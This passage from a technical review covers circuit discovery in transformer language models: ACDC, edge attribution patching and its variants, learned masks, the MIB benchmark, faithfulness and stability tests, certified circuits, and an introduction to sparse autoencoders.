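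Saturation causes the same trouble here as it does for inputs. Suppose the output is $1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - a)$, where $a$ is an activation, and the swap changes $a$ from 2 to 0. The estimated change is 0, but the true change is −1. For the reverse swap, from 0 to 2, the gradient at the starting point is 1, so the estimate is 2, twice the true change.

### Greedy search and the greater-than circuit

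A list of important components is not yet a circuit, because it leaves out the connections. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* introduced ACDC, a search algorithm that tests edges with exact patches:

1. Choose a set of prompts, a corrupted version of each, and a threshold $\tau$. Start with the model's full graph.
2. Take the component closest to the output. For one of its incoming edges, replace the activation that passes along the edge with its value on the corrupted prompt.
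3. Measure how much further this moves the output probabilities from those of the full model. The usual measure is the KL divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical.
4. If the divergence grows by less than $\tau$, remove the edge for good by leaving it corrupted. Otherwise restore it.
5. Repeat for the component's other incoming edges, then for the next component back, until the search reaches the embeddings. The surviving edges are the circuit.

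One test of ACDC was whether it could recover circuits already found by hand. In 2023, Hanna, Liu and Variengien studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17". The model favours two-digit endings above 32. They found that attention heads carry information about the starting year to the end of the sentence, where later MLP layers raise the scores of larger numbers. On this task, ACDC kept 68 of the model's roughly 32,000 edges, or about 0.2 percent. All 68 were in the circuit found by hand, and they covered all five of its component types.

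The search is greedy, meaning it never reconsiders an edge it has removed. If two heads can do the same job, the circuit may therefore include only one of them, and which one can depend on the order of the search. A higher threshold leaves a smaller circuit. Repeated runs also produce different circuits, although *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) found them largely interchangeable.

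### Edge attribution patching

ACDC still needs at least one run of the model per edge. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) replaced these runs with gradient estimates, a method called edge attribution patching (EAP). An edge from component $u$ to component $v$ gets the score

$$s(u \to v) = (a_u - a'_u)\cdot\frac{\partial m}{\partial h_v}$$

where $a_u$ and $a'_u$ are the outputs of $u$ on the original and corrupted prompts, and $h_v$ is the input to $v$. The formula works because components add their outputs to the residual stream. Corrupting a single edge therefore changes the input to $v$ by exactly the change in the output of $u$. One backward pass gives the gradient at every component's input, which is enough to score all the edges. The researcher then keeps the highest-scoring edges up to some chosen number. Ranking them by absolute value also keeps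 edges that work against the right answer.

KL divergence, ACDC's usual measure, does not work with EAP. It is at its minimum of zero when the model is compared with itself, so its gradient there is also zero and every edge would score zero. Using the logit difference instead avoids this problem. Averaged over the tasks in the EAP paper, EAP recovered circuits previously found by hand better than ACDC did.

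To deal with saturation, Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov combined EAP with integrated gradients in 2024. Their method, EAP-IG, moves the input embeddings in $n$ steps from the corrupted prompt's values, $e'$, to the original prompt's values, $e$, and averages the gradient:

$$s(u \to v) = (a_u - a'_u)\cdot\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\left.\frac{\partial m}{\partial h_v}\right|_{e' + \frac{k}{n}(e - e')}$$

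Researchers commonly use five steps for EAP-IG, which then takes about five times as much compute as EAP. One variant interpolates between activations inside the network, one layer at a time, so its compute also grows with the number of layers. Another variant, EAP-GP, departs from the straight path. According to *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software library for circuit discovery, EAP-GP takes about twice as much compute as EAP-IG and can help where the straight path crosses saturated regions. *CircuitKIT* recommends EAP-IG as the default.

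These methods normally give an edge one score for the whole prompt, even though a head may do different jobs at different tokens. In the name-completion task, for example, the S-inhibition heads matter at the end of the sentence. Position-aware EAP scores an edge separately at each token position, and *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that the resulting circuits reproduce the model's behaviour equally well with fewer edges. Separate scores require each position to play the same role in every prompt, which is easier to ensure with sentence templates than with ordinary text.

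EAP-IG does not determine how many edges to keep. In *Mechanism Shift During Post-training from Autoregressive to Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Kong, Lee and Jo (2026) used it to compare two 7-billion-parameter models with versions retrained to fill in masked text in any order. They kept the top 1,000 edges for every model and task, and described these as summaries of where attribution was highest rather than complete circuits. For Qwen2.5-7B and its retrained version, the two sets shared 29 percent of their combined edges on the greater-than task and 0.8 percent on an arithmetic puzzle that requires planning ahead.

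### Learned masks

EAP and EAP-IG both score edges one at a time. A different approach is to train a mask over all the edges together. In *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (2024), Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues did this while leaving the model's own weights fixed. The general procedure is as follows:

1. Give each edge a mask value between 0 and 1.
2. Run the model with a mixture on every edge. At a mask value of 0.7, the edge carries 70 percent of the activation computed in this run and 30 percent of the one from the corrupted prompt.
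3. Adjust the mask values by gradient descent to keep the output close to the full model's, with a penalty for each edge that stays open.
4. Round the final values to 0 or 1. The open edges are the circuit.

Because the mask covers many edges at once, training can account for how they interact. But the size of the penalty determines the size of the circuit, so researchers who want circuits of several sizes must train a mask for each. Training can also be unstable.

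Arora and colleagues avoid this by training one ranking of components for circuits of all sizes. At each training step, their method, MAttr, draws a random budget $k$ and gives component $i$, with learned score $s_i$, the mask value $\sigma(s_i + c_k)$. The function $\sigma$ smoothly maps any number to one between 0 and 1, and the method chooses $c_k$ so that the mask values add up to $k$. Each component's mask value rises with the budget, so smaller circuits nest inside larger ones. Arora and colleagues proved that after a single training step the scores are, on average, a form of integrated gradients. Further training corrects the ranking by its effect on the loss.

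### Errors in the gradient estimates

Gradient estimates tend to be worse for MLP layers than for attention heads. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared attribution patching with exact patching on 100 pairs of name-completion prompts. For MLP outputs in GPT-2 Large, the correlation was 0.006, so the estimates were practically useless. Arora and colleagues likewise found that the weaker gradient methods disagreed with MAttr about MLP layers but not about attention heads.

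Edin and colleagues give simple examples of gradients misestimating the effect of setting an input to zero. Suppose an input of 3 is multiplied by 4 to make a query of 12 and by 5 to make a key of 15. The attention score is their product, 180, and setting the input to zero would lower it by 180. The gradient is $4 \times 15 + 5 \times 12 = 120$, so the estimated drop is $3 \times 120 = 360$, twice the true drop. The estimate is too large because it adds the effect through the query to the effect through the key, computing each with the other held at its original value.

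Attention can also hide an effect completely. If a head attends equally to two positions that hold the same information, lowering the attention score of one shifts attention to the other. The output stays the same, and the gradient for either score is close to zero, even though lowering both would change the output. Edin and colleagues call this attention self-repair. They found it in every input they examined, averaging 65 to 1,200 times per input depending on the model and dataset.

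One remedy is to change the rules of the backward pass. RelP, by Rezaei Jafari and colleagues, takes its rules from layer-wise relevance propagation, an older technique for image models that divides the output among the inputs of each layer in turn. RelP treats attention weights and normalisation factors as constants and halves the credit for products. On the MLP outputs where attribution patching had a correlation of 0.006 with exact patching, RelP reached 0.956 with the same amount of compute. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) uses it as a direct replacement for gradients in EAP. Edin and colleagues object that holding attention weights constant discards information. In the name-completion circuit, the S-inhibition heads work by redirecting the name movers' attention, and this rule blocks that route. Their method, GIM, keeps attention in the calculation but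 flattens it during the backward pass, so that positions that could replace one another no longer cancel out.

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, keep the ordinary gradient and estimate its error. If $\delta = a' - a$ is the change in the activation and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the gradient itself changes, then

$$m(a + \delta) - m(a) = \delta\cdot\frac{\partial m}{\partial a} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top} H\,\delta + \text{remainder}$$

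Attribution patching keeps only the first-order term of the Taylor expansion of a patch's effect. The second-order term usually accounts for most of the error, and one extra backward pass is enough to compute it. This term depends mainly on how later layers respond to the patch. When Zhang and Wang corrected the estimates using only the patched neuron's own nonlinearity, the errors exceeded 750 percent, which was worse than no correction.

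The table gives their errors for the five components with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects. The method in the last column splits the patch into five smaller steps and corrects each one.

| Model and task | Attribution patching | Second-order correction | Correction in five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, names | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 |
| GPT-2 small, greater-than | 44.1 | 33.8 | 23.3 |
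| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, greater-than | 19.5 | 7.8 | 6.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, factual recall | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 |

Model size does not determine how large the error is. The estimates for names were about as good in Llama as in the much smaller GPT-2, while those for factual recall were poor and hardly improved. In Pythia-410M, the patch changed the activations so much that a single correction overshot. In the factual and greater-than prompts, one token was replaced with a random one, so more natural changes might give different errors.

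Such errors matter most near the boundary of a circuit. On the name task in GPT-2, attribution patching found 19 of the 20 heads with the largest effects. It underestimated the other head by a factor of 4.4 and ranked it 27th instead of 7th, so a circuit of 20 heads would have left it out. Zhang and Wang propose checking for such errors by comparing the second-order term with the first-order term. When they flagged every component in Pythia-410M for which the ratio exceeded 0.3, they caught 89 percent of the estimates that were off by more than half, but only 36 percent of the flagged estimates were that far off. Researchers can then correct or exactly patch only the flagged components.

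Estimating single patches more accurately is not always the goal, because building a circuit involves changing many parts of the model at once. GIM was designed to estimate the effect of changing several interacting components together. On 12 of 13 combinations of model and task, it was worse than ordinary attribution patching at predicting the effect of patching one component.

### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

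Until recently, each new search method was evaluated with its own tasks and measures. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark to make results comparable. One track scores methods for finding circuits, and the other scores methods for finding the variables of a hypothesised algorithm. The circuit track uses GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B. Its tasks are name completion, two-digit addition and subtraction, multiple-choice questions about an object's colour, and easier and harder sets of school science questions. Each prompt comes with fixed altered versions, because a different alteration would define a different task. The organisers score submissions to a public leaderboard on private prompts.

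For a circuit $C$, faithfulness is the share of the model's behaviour that remains when everything outside the circuit takes its value from the altered prompt:

$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)}$$

Here $m$ is the logit difference, $N$ is the full model and $\varnothing$ is the model with every component altered. A value of 1 means that the circuit prefers the right answer exactly as strongly as the model does. Methods have to supply circuits $C_k$ of several sizes, from 0.1 percent of the edges upwards, and the benchmark combines the results into two scores:

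$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk \qquad\qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 \left|1 - f(C_k)\right|dk$$

The circuit performance ratio (CPR) measures how well circuits perform the task, and higher values are better. The circuit-model distance (CMD) measures how closely they match the model, with lower values meaning a closer match. Mueller and colleagues recommend CPR for finding components that help with a task, and CMD for explaining everything the model does, including what it does badly.

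Neither score measures whether a method has found the true circuit, which is unknown for ordinary models. The benchmark therefore also includes a small transformer trained to contain a known circuit for the name task, an idea taken from an earlier collection called InterpBench. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) explains that some InterpBench models begin as short programs. A compiler turns each program into transformer weights, and researchers then train a second transformer to perform the same computation with more natural-looking weights. On the known circuit, a method's score is the probability that it ranks a true edge above a false one, so guessing gives about 0.5.

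The table shows a selection of the original results. All columns except the first give the CMD.

| Method | Known circuit (higher is better) | Names, GPT-2 small | Names, Llama | Arithmetic, Llama | Colours, Qwen | Harder science, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| Exact edge patching | 0.28 | 0.02 | – | – | 0.36 | – |
| EAP | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.18 |
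| EAP-IG, inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.08 | 0.22 |
| EAP-IG, activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.37 |
| Learned edge mask | 0.74 | 0.03 | – | – | 0.20 | – |

EAP-IG on inputs did best overall. Plain EAP was close on CMD but further behind on CPR, where Edin and colleagues give averages of 1.56 for EAP-IG and 0.93 for EAP. Exact patching was too slow for the larger models, and it did worse than chance on the known circuit. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they ran it on too few examples, and that testing edges one at a time may poorly predict the effect of removing many together. If the second explanation is right, EAP would still have some error even if its gradient estimates were perfect.

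EAP and EAP-IG miss edges in known circuits more often than they add wrong ones. On 16 InterpBench models, *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) found that missed edges made up 72 percent of EAP's errors and 75 percent of EAP-IG's. EAP-IG missed an average of 1.65 edges per model and wrongly added 0.54. The InterpBench models are much simpler than real language models, so the proportions may not hold for those.

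### Later entries and the problem of overshoot

Later methods improved on these results, though mostly on CPR. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports on a competition that used the benchmark. One team averaged the scores of three EAP variants with those of a learned mask, which it initialised with EAP-IG scores to speed up training. Its CPR on the name task in GPT-2 was 2.43, compared with 1.85 for EAP-IG. Another team recomputed the EAP-IG scores on resampled data and dropped edges whose scores kept changing sign. Its circuits matched the model closely on most tasks, but on colour questions in Llama their CMD was 0.45, compared with 0.14 for EAP-IG. A third team scored whole paths from input to output, which worked well on the name task in GPT-2 but poorly in Qwen. GIM later reached an average CPR of 2.13, with a CMD similar to that of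 EAP-IG.

In September 2026, Arora and colleagues reported that MAttr ranked first on the leaderboard with an average CPR of 5.6, compared with 1.95 for the next entry. Circuits that matched the model's behavior at every size would score 1, so MAttr's circuits prefer the right answer far more strongly than the model does. This can happen because the ranking puts components that help the right answer first and those that oppose it, such as the negative name movers, last.

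Arora and colleagues acknowledge this flaw in CPR and a second one. Half of the area that CPR measures comes from circuits containing 50 to 100 percent of the model, where it is easy to score well. Even a random ranking scores about 0.25 there, because its faithfulness must reach 1 when the circuit includes the whole model. They therefore also measured how often the right answer still scored higher than the wrong one, giving more weight to small circuits. On this measure, MAttr did better than integrated gradients for some types of component and slightly worse for others.

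Vaidyanathan and colleagues then compared MAttr's published circuits with those from their own method, JuntaLearner, on the benchmark's 12 combinations of model and task. Their totals imply an average CMD of about 0.24 for JuntaLearner and 0.92 for MAttr. Random rankings scored around 0.7 in the original study, but they ranked edges, whereas these later circuits consisted of whole components. MAttr is therefore much better at finding components that promote the right answer than at reproducing how strongly the model prefers it.

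JuntaLearner learns which groups of components do the most damage when corrupted, starting with large groups and gradually shrinking them. Corrupting large groups can reveal components that substitute for one another, which patching one component at a time can miss. MAttr instead corrupts everything outside the circuit. In a separate comparison on 15 combinations of model and task, using only attention heads, the two methods' circuits preserved the behaviour about equally well (0.59 for JuntaLearner and 0.58 for MAttr), but corrupting JuntaLearner's circuits disrupted it more (0.65 compared with 0.55). Patching each head exactly and ranking the heads by their effects did almost as well as JuntaLearner, scoring 0.59 for preserving the behaviour and 0.64 for disrupting it. Exact patching was also faster on the two smaller models. JuntaLearner saved time only on Llama-3.1-8B, where it trained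 in about 15 minutes on the task that took exact patching 97 minutes.

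## Testing whether a circuit is correct

A search method always returns some set of edges, even if the model has no distinct mechanism for the task. Whether a proposed circuit passes a test of correctness depends on how researchers ablate the rest of the model, how they score the output and which prompts they use. Since 2024, several groups have studied how much these choices affect the results.

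### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Let $F(M)$ be the full model's average score on a task, such as its logit difference, and $F(C)$ its score when everything outside circuit $C$ is ablated. Write $M \setminus K$ and $C \setminus K$ for the model and the circuit after both also lose a set of components $K$. The three criteria that Wang and colleagues applied to the name-completion circuit are then:

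- Faithfulness: $|F(M) - F(C)|$ is small.
- Completeness: $|F(M \setminus K) - F(C \setminus K)|$ is small for every set $K$ of the circuit's components.
- Minimality: for every component $v$ in the circuit, there is some set $K$ of its other components for which $|F(C \setminus K) - F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\}))|$ is large.

A circuit can be faithful but incomplete if two components do the same job. Suppose head P detects the repeated name, and heads A and B can each use P's output to raise the score of the right answer. The logit difference is 4 when P and at least one of A and B work, and 0 otherwise. A circuit that contains only P and A therefore reproduces the full difference of 4, but it is incomplete because it leaves out B.

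| Ablated head | Full model | Circuit of P and A |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 |
| P | 0 | 0 |
| A | 4 | 0 |

The circuit, which consists of heads P and A, is perfectly faithful. It is also minimal, because removing either head reduces its score to 0. But it is incomplete because it omits B. When A is removed, the full model still succeeds through B, while the circuit fails. Ablating the whole circuit would not reveal the omission, because B cannot work without P. Adding B makes the circuit complete and keeps it minimal, because removing B lowers its score once A is gone.

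A full check of completeness is rarely practical, since the 26 heads of the name-completion circuit alone have about 67 million subsets.

### How the ablation affects the score

*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) compared the methods of seven earlier studies and found that no two were the same. The studies differed in how finely they divided the model, whether they ablated components or edges, and what values they substituted. They also differed in which token positions they changed, whether they started from the clean or the corrupted prompt, and whether they intervened on the circuit or on the rest of the model.

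Miller and colleagues then retested the name-completion circuit, whose original score of 87 percent came from mean ablation of whole heads at specific token positions. Ablating edges instead gave much higher scores. When the edge test also distinguished token positions, the median was well above 100 percent, meaning that the circuit favored the right name by a larger margin than the full model did. This version of the test is the closest to the circuit Wang and colleagues described. Resample ablation lowered the scores, as did ablating at every token position.

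A circuit's score also depends on whether the logit differences are averaged before or after computing percentages. Suppose the model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 3 and 1. Averaging first gives $2 / 2.25$, or 89 percent. Computing a percentage for each prompt first gives 75 and 200 percent, which average 137.5 percent. Wang and colleagues averaged first, and computing percentages first gave substantially higher scores for their circuit. Scores also varied widely between prompts, with a few in the tens of thousands of percent, as can happen when the model's own logit difference is close to zero. The circuit therefore matches the model on average but not on many individual prompts.

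The choice of ablation also partly defines the task. Miller and colleagues illustrate this with a tiny transformer, compiled from a program, that computes what share of the characters so far are "x". One of its edges carries only information about token positions. Positions are the same in every input, so replacing the edge's activations with those from another input doesn't impair the model, but setting them to zero does. The edge therefore belongs to the circuit only under zero ablation. The study that introduced ACDC used the zero-ablation circuit as the correct answer, but tested search methods that substituted activations from other inputs. When Miller and colleagues instead used the circuit defined by substitution and ran all three methods on edges, each method recovered it perfectly.

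### Statistical tests of published circuits

A faithfulness score does not come with a standard for what counts as good enough. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, proposed three strict statistical tests:

- Equivalence: on a random prompt, the circuit and the model should be about equally likely to score higher. The circuit fails if the data show that its chance of winning lies outside the range from 40 to 60 percent.
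- Independence: once the circuit is ablated, the scores of what remains should be statistically independent of the full model's scores.
- Minimality: removing any edge of the circuit should matter more than removing an edge from a random path that the researchers have added to it. The threshold is 90 percent of such added edges, with a correction for testing many edges.

They applied the tests to six circuits. Two came from compiled transformers, where the correct circuit is known, and four from trained models.

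| Circuit | Model | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversing a sequence | Compiled | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Share of "x" characters | Compiled | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Small transformer | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Completing Python documentation | Small transformer | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Name completion | GPT-2 small | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-than | GPT-2 small | Fail | Fail | Fail |

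The equivalence test is very strict because it counts how often the circuit scores higher than the model and ignores the size of the difference, so a circuit that scored slightly lower on every prompt would fail. However, a circuit passes the first two tests unless the data provide clear evidence against it, and Shi and colleagues did not measure how often a flawed circuit would pass.

Shi and colleagues also compared each circuit with 100 random circuits from the same model. The name-completion and greater-than circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90 percent of the model's edges. But both circuits contained unnecessary edges. Removing about 20 percent of the edges from the name-completion circuit and 50 percent from the greater-than circuit caused little loss of faithfulness.

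Measuring the damage from ablating a circuit was less informative. When ablation replaced activations with those from altered prompts, ablating either GPT-2 circuit did more damage than ablating the entire model. This did not happen with zero ablation, so the result probably reflects the altered prompts rather than the circuits.

### Circuits that change with the data

If a circuit is a property of the model, a new sample of prompts for the same task should produce roughly the same circuit. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, tested this with EAP-IG on name completion, greater-than and subject–verb agreement tasks, using GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B. They measured the overlap between two circuits with the Jaccard index, which is the number of edges the circuits share divided by the number that appear in at least one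 of them. Two circuits of 100 edges each that share 72 have an index of $72/128$, or 0.56.

| Change to the prompts | Average Jaccard index | Prompts on which circuit and model disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Resampling the same dataset | 0.56 | 44% |
| Generating a new dataset | 0.79 | 30% |
| Paraphrasing | 0.80 | 15% |

For resampling, they drew 100 datasets from the original with replacement, so each repeated some prompts and left others out. This changed the circuits much more than paraphrasing did. Changing the method could have an even larger effect. In one greater-than comparison on the instruction-tuned Llama, the circuit from one variant of EAP-IG had an overlap of only 0.09 with the reference circuit.

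Some of the variation comes from the model itself. When Méloux and colleagues patched edges exactly in GPT-2 small, the standard deviation of an edge's effect across prompts was often about half its average. With EAP's estimates, the standard deviation often exceeded the average. Because only the top-scoring edges are selected, small differences in score can produce different circuits.

Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable if its average index is above 0.8 over at least 100 resamples. This threshold is strict for small circuits, since replacing one edge in a seven-edge circuit lowers the index to $6/8$, or 0.75. On the name task, the instruction-tuned Llama's circuits had only 3 to 12 edges, and their outputs did not match the model's on at least 69 percent of prompts. Their instability is therefore weak evidence about the stability of circuits that reproduce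 the model's behaviour.

### Dead salmon and random networks

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in its brain where activity seemed to predict the emotions in the pictures. The analysis tested many places without correcting for the number of tests, so some appeared predictive by chance.

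*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability methods can produce false findings. It demonstrates this on BERT, an older language model, with random weights. Several directions in the model's activations for 300 sentences from film reviews correlated with whether the review was positive, at the 5 percent significance level. A simple classifier trained on the activations also predicted this to some extent. Correcting for multiple tests would remove the correlations. Other artefacts are harder to remove because their effects are well above chance, and only a comparison with a random network reveals them as artefacts. The paper also cites exhaustive searches for circuits in toy networks, which found many incompatible explanations even when the weights were random.

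The proposed remedy is to repeat the whole analysis on null models, which lack the mechanism in question. A null model might be the same architecture with random weights, the trained model with one block's weights randomized, or a checkpoint from partway through training. If the real model scores higher than all of $B$ null models, the p-value is $1/(B+1)$, so 20 null models are enough for a p-value below 0.05. Shi and colleagues instead compared against random circuits from the trained model, which tests whether the choice of edges matters. Repeating the analysis on a random network tests whether the search would find an equally good circuit without any learned mechanism.

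*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that better methods do not make such controls unnecessary, because many of the improvements so far, such as random baselines, are themselves statistical controls that researchers introduced case by case. Null models have limits, though, since a circuit may easily beat a random network while a different circuit explains the trained model equally well.

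### Different circuits for the same mechanism

Bayat Makou and colleagues examined whether circuits with different edges necessarily reflect different mechanisms. They used a copying task in which the model sees a sequence such as "A B C D", then unrelated words, then "A B C", and must predict "D". The task stays the same whether the words are common or rare, so they built one set of prompts from each of four word-frequency bands, plus a mixed control set. They ran ACDC three times per set on each of five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, which gave 75 circuits. Each circuit outperformed 100 random circuits of the same size.

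The circuits worked almost equally well on all bands, with an average accuracy only 2 to 3 percentage points higher on their own band than on the others, even though their overlap suggested that they were specialised. In every model, circuits from the same band overlapped slightly more than those from different bands, with average overlap indices differing by only 0.013 to 0.032. In the four larger models, edges that appeared in the circuits for at least three of the five prompt sets were enough to recover nearly all of the full circuits' accuracy.

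Repeated runs on the same band gave similar results. In the largest model, only 21 to 27 percent of edges appeared in all three runs, yet each circuit performed about as well on another run's prompts as on its own.

A control experiment checked whether the tests could detect a real difference, using small transformers trained on a task with two rules. A word at the start of the prompt indicated whether to copy from the prompt or to answer from a memorised table. In six of these models, separate ablations confirmed that copying relied on attention heads and the memorised answers on MLP layers. Circuits for one rule were 99.9 percent accurate on that rule and 58 percent on the other, where guessing between the two possible answers would give 50 percent. The copying result is therefore unlikely to be due to insensitive tests.

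Circuits can transfer well between bands and still describe different routes through the model. In the example with heads P, A and B, a circuit of P and A would be interchangeable with one of P and B. Bayat Makou and colleagues acknowledge that they have not shown whether the models contain several independent routes. They also replaced activations on prompts from one band with activations from another, and in the four larger models the output followed the replacement at least 94 percent of the time. But the replacement worked best in late layers, where the model may already have computed the answer, so the result is stronger evidence that the models store the answer in the same form across bands than that they compute it in the same way.

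The study also shows that a lenient test can hide missing edges. Many researchers keep all the outgoing edges of any component with at least one edge in the circuit. When Bayat Makou and colleagues tested the edges common to all five prompt sets this way, accuracy was 51 to 99 percent, compared with 12 to 62 percent when they kept only the selected edges.

Their results also suggest that some of the instability found by Méloux and colleagues may be specific to EAP-IG. In the four larger Pythia models, EAP-IG circuits recovered only 2 to 15 percent of the model's accuracy, while ACDC circuits of the same size recovered 79 to 99 percent. However, the edges ACDC found also changed from run to run, so a better search method does not remove the problem. Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend running a search at least three times and keeping the edges that appear in most runs.

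### Certified circuits

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, turn repeated searches into a mathematical guarantee. Their procedure works with any search method:

1. Make 1,000 reduced copies of the dataset, deleting each example with probability $p$.
2. Run the search on every copy.
3. Include a component if the search selects it in more than a share $\tau$ of the runs, and exclude it if the search rejects it in more than that share. Otherwise leave it undecided, which also keeps it out of the circuit.

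The guarantee follows from the deletions. If someone adds one example to the dataset, a share $p$ of the reduced copies will not contain it, so the search gives the same results on them as before. One edit can therefore change a component's share of the votes by at most $1 - p$, and $r$ edits by at most $1 - p^r$. A component that starts above $\tau$ keeps a majority if $\tau - (1 - p^r) \ge 0.5$. The largest whole number of edits that satisfies this is

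$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{\log(1.5 - \tau)}{\log p} \right\rfloor$$

For image models, Anani and colleagues usually set $p$ to 0.6 and $\tau$ to 0.95. The fraction is then 1.17, so the guarantee covers a single added, deleted or replaced example. The guarantee holds with 99.9 percent confidence, not certainty, because the vote shares are estimated from 1,000 runs. Covering more edits requires deleting more data. The largest radius they report is 59, which by this formula requires deleting more than 98.8 percent of the examples in each run, whatever the threshold.

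They state that the certified circuit stays unchanged within this radius, but the argument guarantees only that its components keep a majority. Suppose the search always selects a component unless one particular prompt is present, and adding that prompt lowers the share of searches that select the component from 100 to 60 percent. The component still has a majority, but the 95 percent rule would now leave it undecided. Components that were undecided to begin with have no guarantee.

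The certification procedure produced smaller circuits without losing accuracy. On GPT-2 small, with EAP-IG as the search method, certified circuits reached 100 percent accuracy on the name task with 13 percent of the edges, while ordinary EAP-IG circuits needed 30 percent. On the greater-than task, the figures were 1 percent and 4 percent.

The results for images are harder to interpret. On a set of difficult photographs, the full ResNet-101 classifier was right 7 percent of the time and the certified circuits were right 94 percent of the time. But each circuit was built for one class, such as crocodiles, and tested only on images of that class, so a circuit that always answered "crocodile" would have scored 100 percent. Faithfulness also requires a circuit to reproduce the model's behaviour, and a circuit that correctly classifies images the model gets wrong is not doing that.

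The guarantee covers changes to the dataset, but not changes to the ablation, the way prompts are corrupted or the search method. It also does not show that the circuit is correct, since a search that ignored the data and always returned the same edges would be certified at any radius. A radius of 1 is far too small to cover the resampling that Méloux and colleagues used, which leaves out about 37 percent of the original examples on average.

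## Choosing the units: neurons, learned features or weights

A circuit search can only return components from its list of candidates. Wang and colleagues, for example, searched among attention heads, so the circuit they found consists of attention heads. For the MLP layers, which hold most of a transformer's weights, researchers usually want a smaller unit than the whole layer. The neuron is the obvious choice, but in the early 2020s many researchers replaced it with features that a second network learns from the model's activations. In late 2026 several groups argued that neurons are better units than researchers had assumed.

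### Why many researchers left neurons

Shone and Dunlap list three observations that motivate moving away from neurons as the unit: single neurons respond to unrelated inputs, the way a model represents a concept seems to change from layer to layer, and some computations, such as recalling a fact, seem to involve many neurons. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Anthropic (2023) concluded that the neuron is not a natural unit for human understanding. That study examined a small one-layer transformer. Cammarata recalls that its median neuron scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability, meaning the rater could not form any hypothesis about it. An automated project that Cammarata started at OpenAI found about 1.7 percent of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

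Superposition was a discouraging explanation for why one neuron responds to several different things. If it is the cause, those things may have nothing in common, and researchers would first have to recover the underlying directions.

But a neuron can respond to unrelated things without superposition, as *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out. Suppose a layer has two neurons and only two features, cats along the direction (0.71, 0.71) and cars along (0.71, −0.71). The features do not interfere because their directions are at right angles, but the first neuron responds equally to both. Rotating the axes would separate them. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* reports a possible example in AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. Principal components, which are perpendicular directions that capture the most variation,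 gave more complete and more understandable explanations than neurons did. This counts against using neurons as the units in AlexNet, but it does not show superposition, because a layer never has more principal components than neurons.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to recover features even when there are more of them than neurons. Researchers collect activations from one place in a model, such as an MLP layer or the residual stream, and train the SAE to rewrite each one as a sum of a few features. For an activation $x$, the encoder computes how strongly each feature is present, and the decoder rebuilds the activation from these strengths:

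$$f = \text{ReLU}\big(W_\text{enc}(x - b_\text{pre}) + b_\text{enc}\big) \qquad\qquad \hat{x} = W_\text{dec}\,f + b_\text{pre}$$

The $b$ terms are learned offsets. Each column of $W_\text{dec}$ is the direction of one feature, and $f_i$ is that feature's strength. Training minimises the loss

$$L = \lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert^2 + \lambda\sum_i f_i$$

The squared term penalises poor reconstruction, the sum penalises using many features, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. Researchers usually fix the length of every column at 1, because otherwise training could reduce the penalty just by making the strengths tiny and the columns long.

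In a small example, a layer has two neurons, whose activations can be negative, and three features, A, B and C, whose directions are 120 degrees apart. The encoder compares the activation with each direction, with all offsets set to zero.

| Features present, at strength 1 | Activations of the two neurons | Match with A, B and C | Strengths after the ReLU | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 | (1, 0) |
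| B | (−0.5, 0.87) | −0.5, 1, −0.5 | 0, 1, 0 | (−0.5, 0.87) |
| C | (−0.5, −0.87) | −0.5, −0.5, 1 | 0, 0, 1 | (−0.5, −0.87) |
| A and B | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | (0.25, 0.43) |
| A, B and C | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | (0, 0) |

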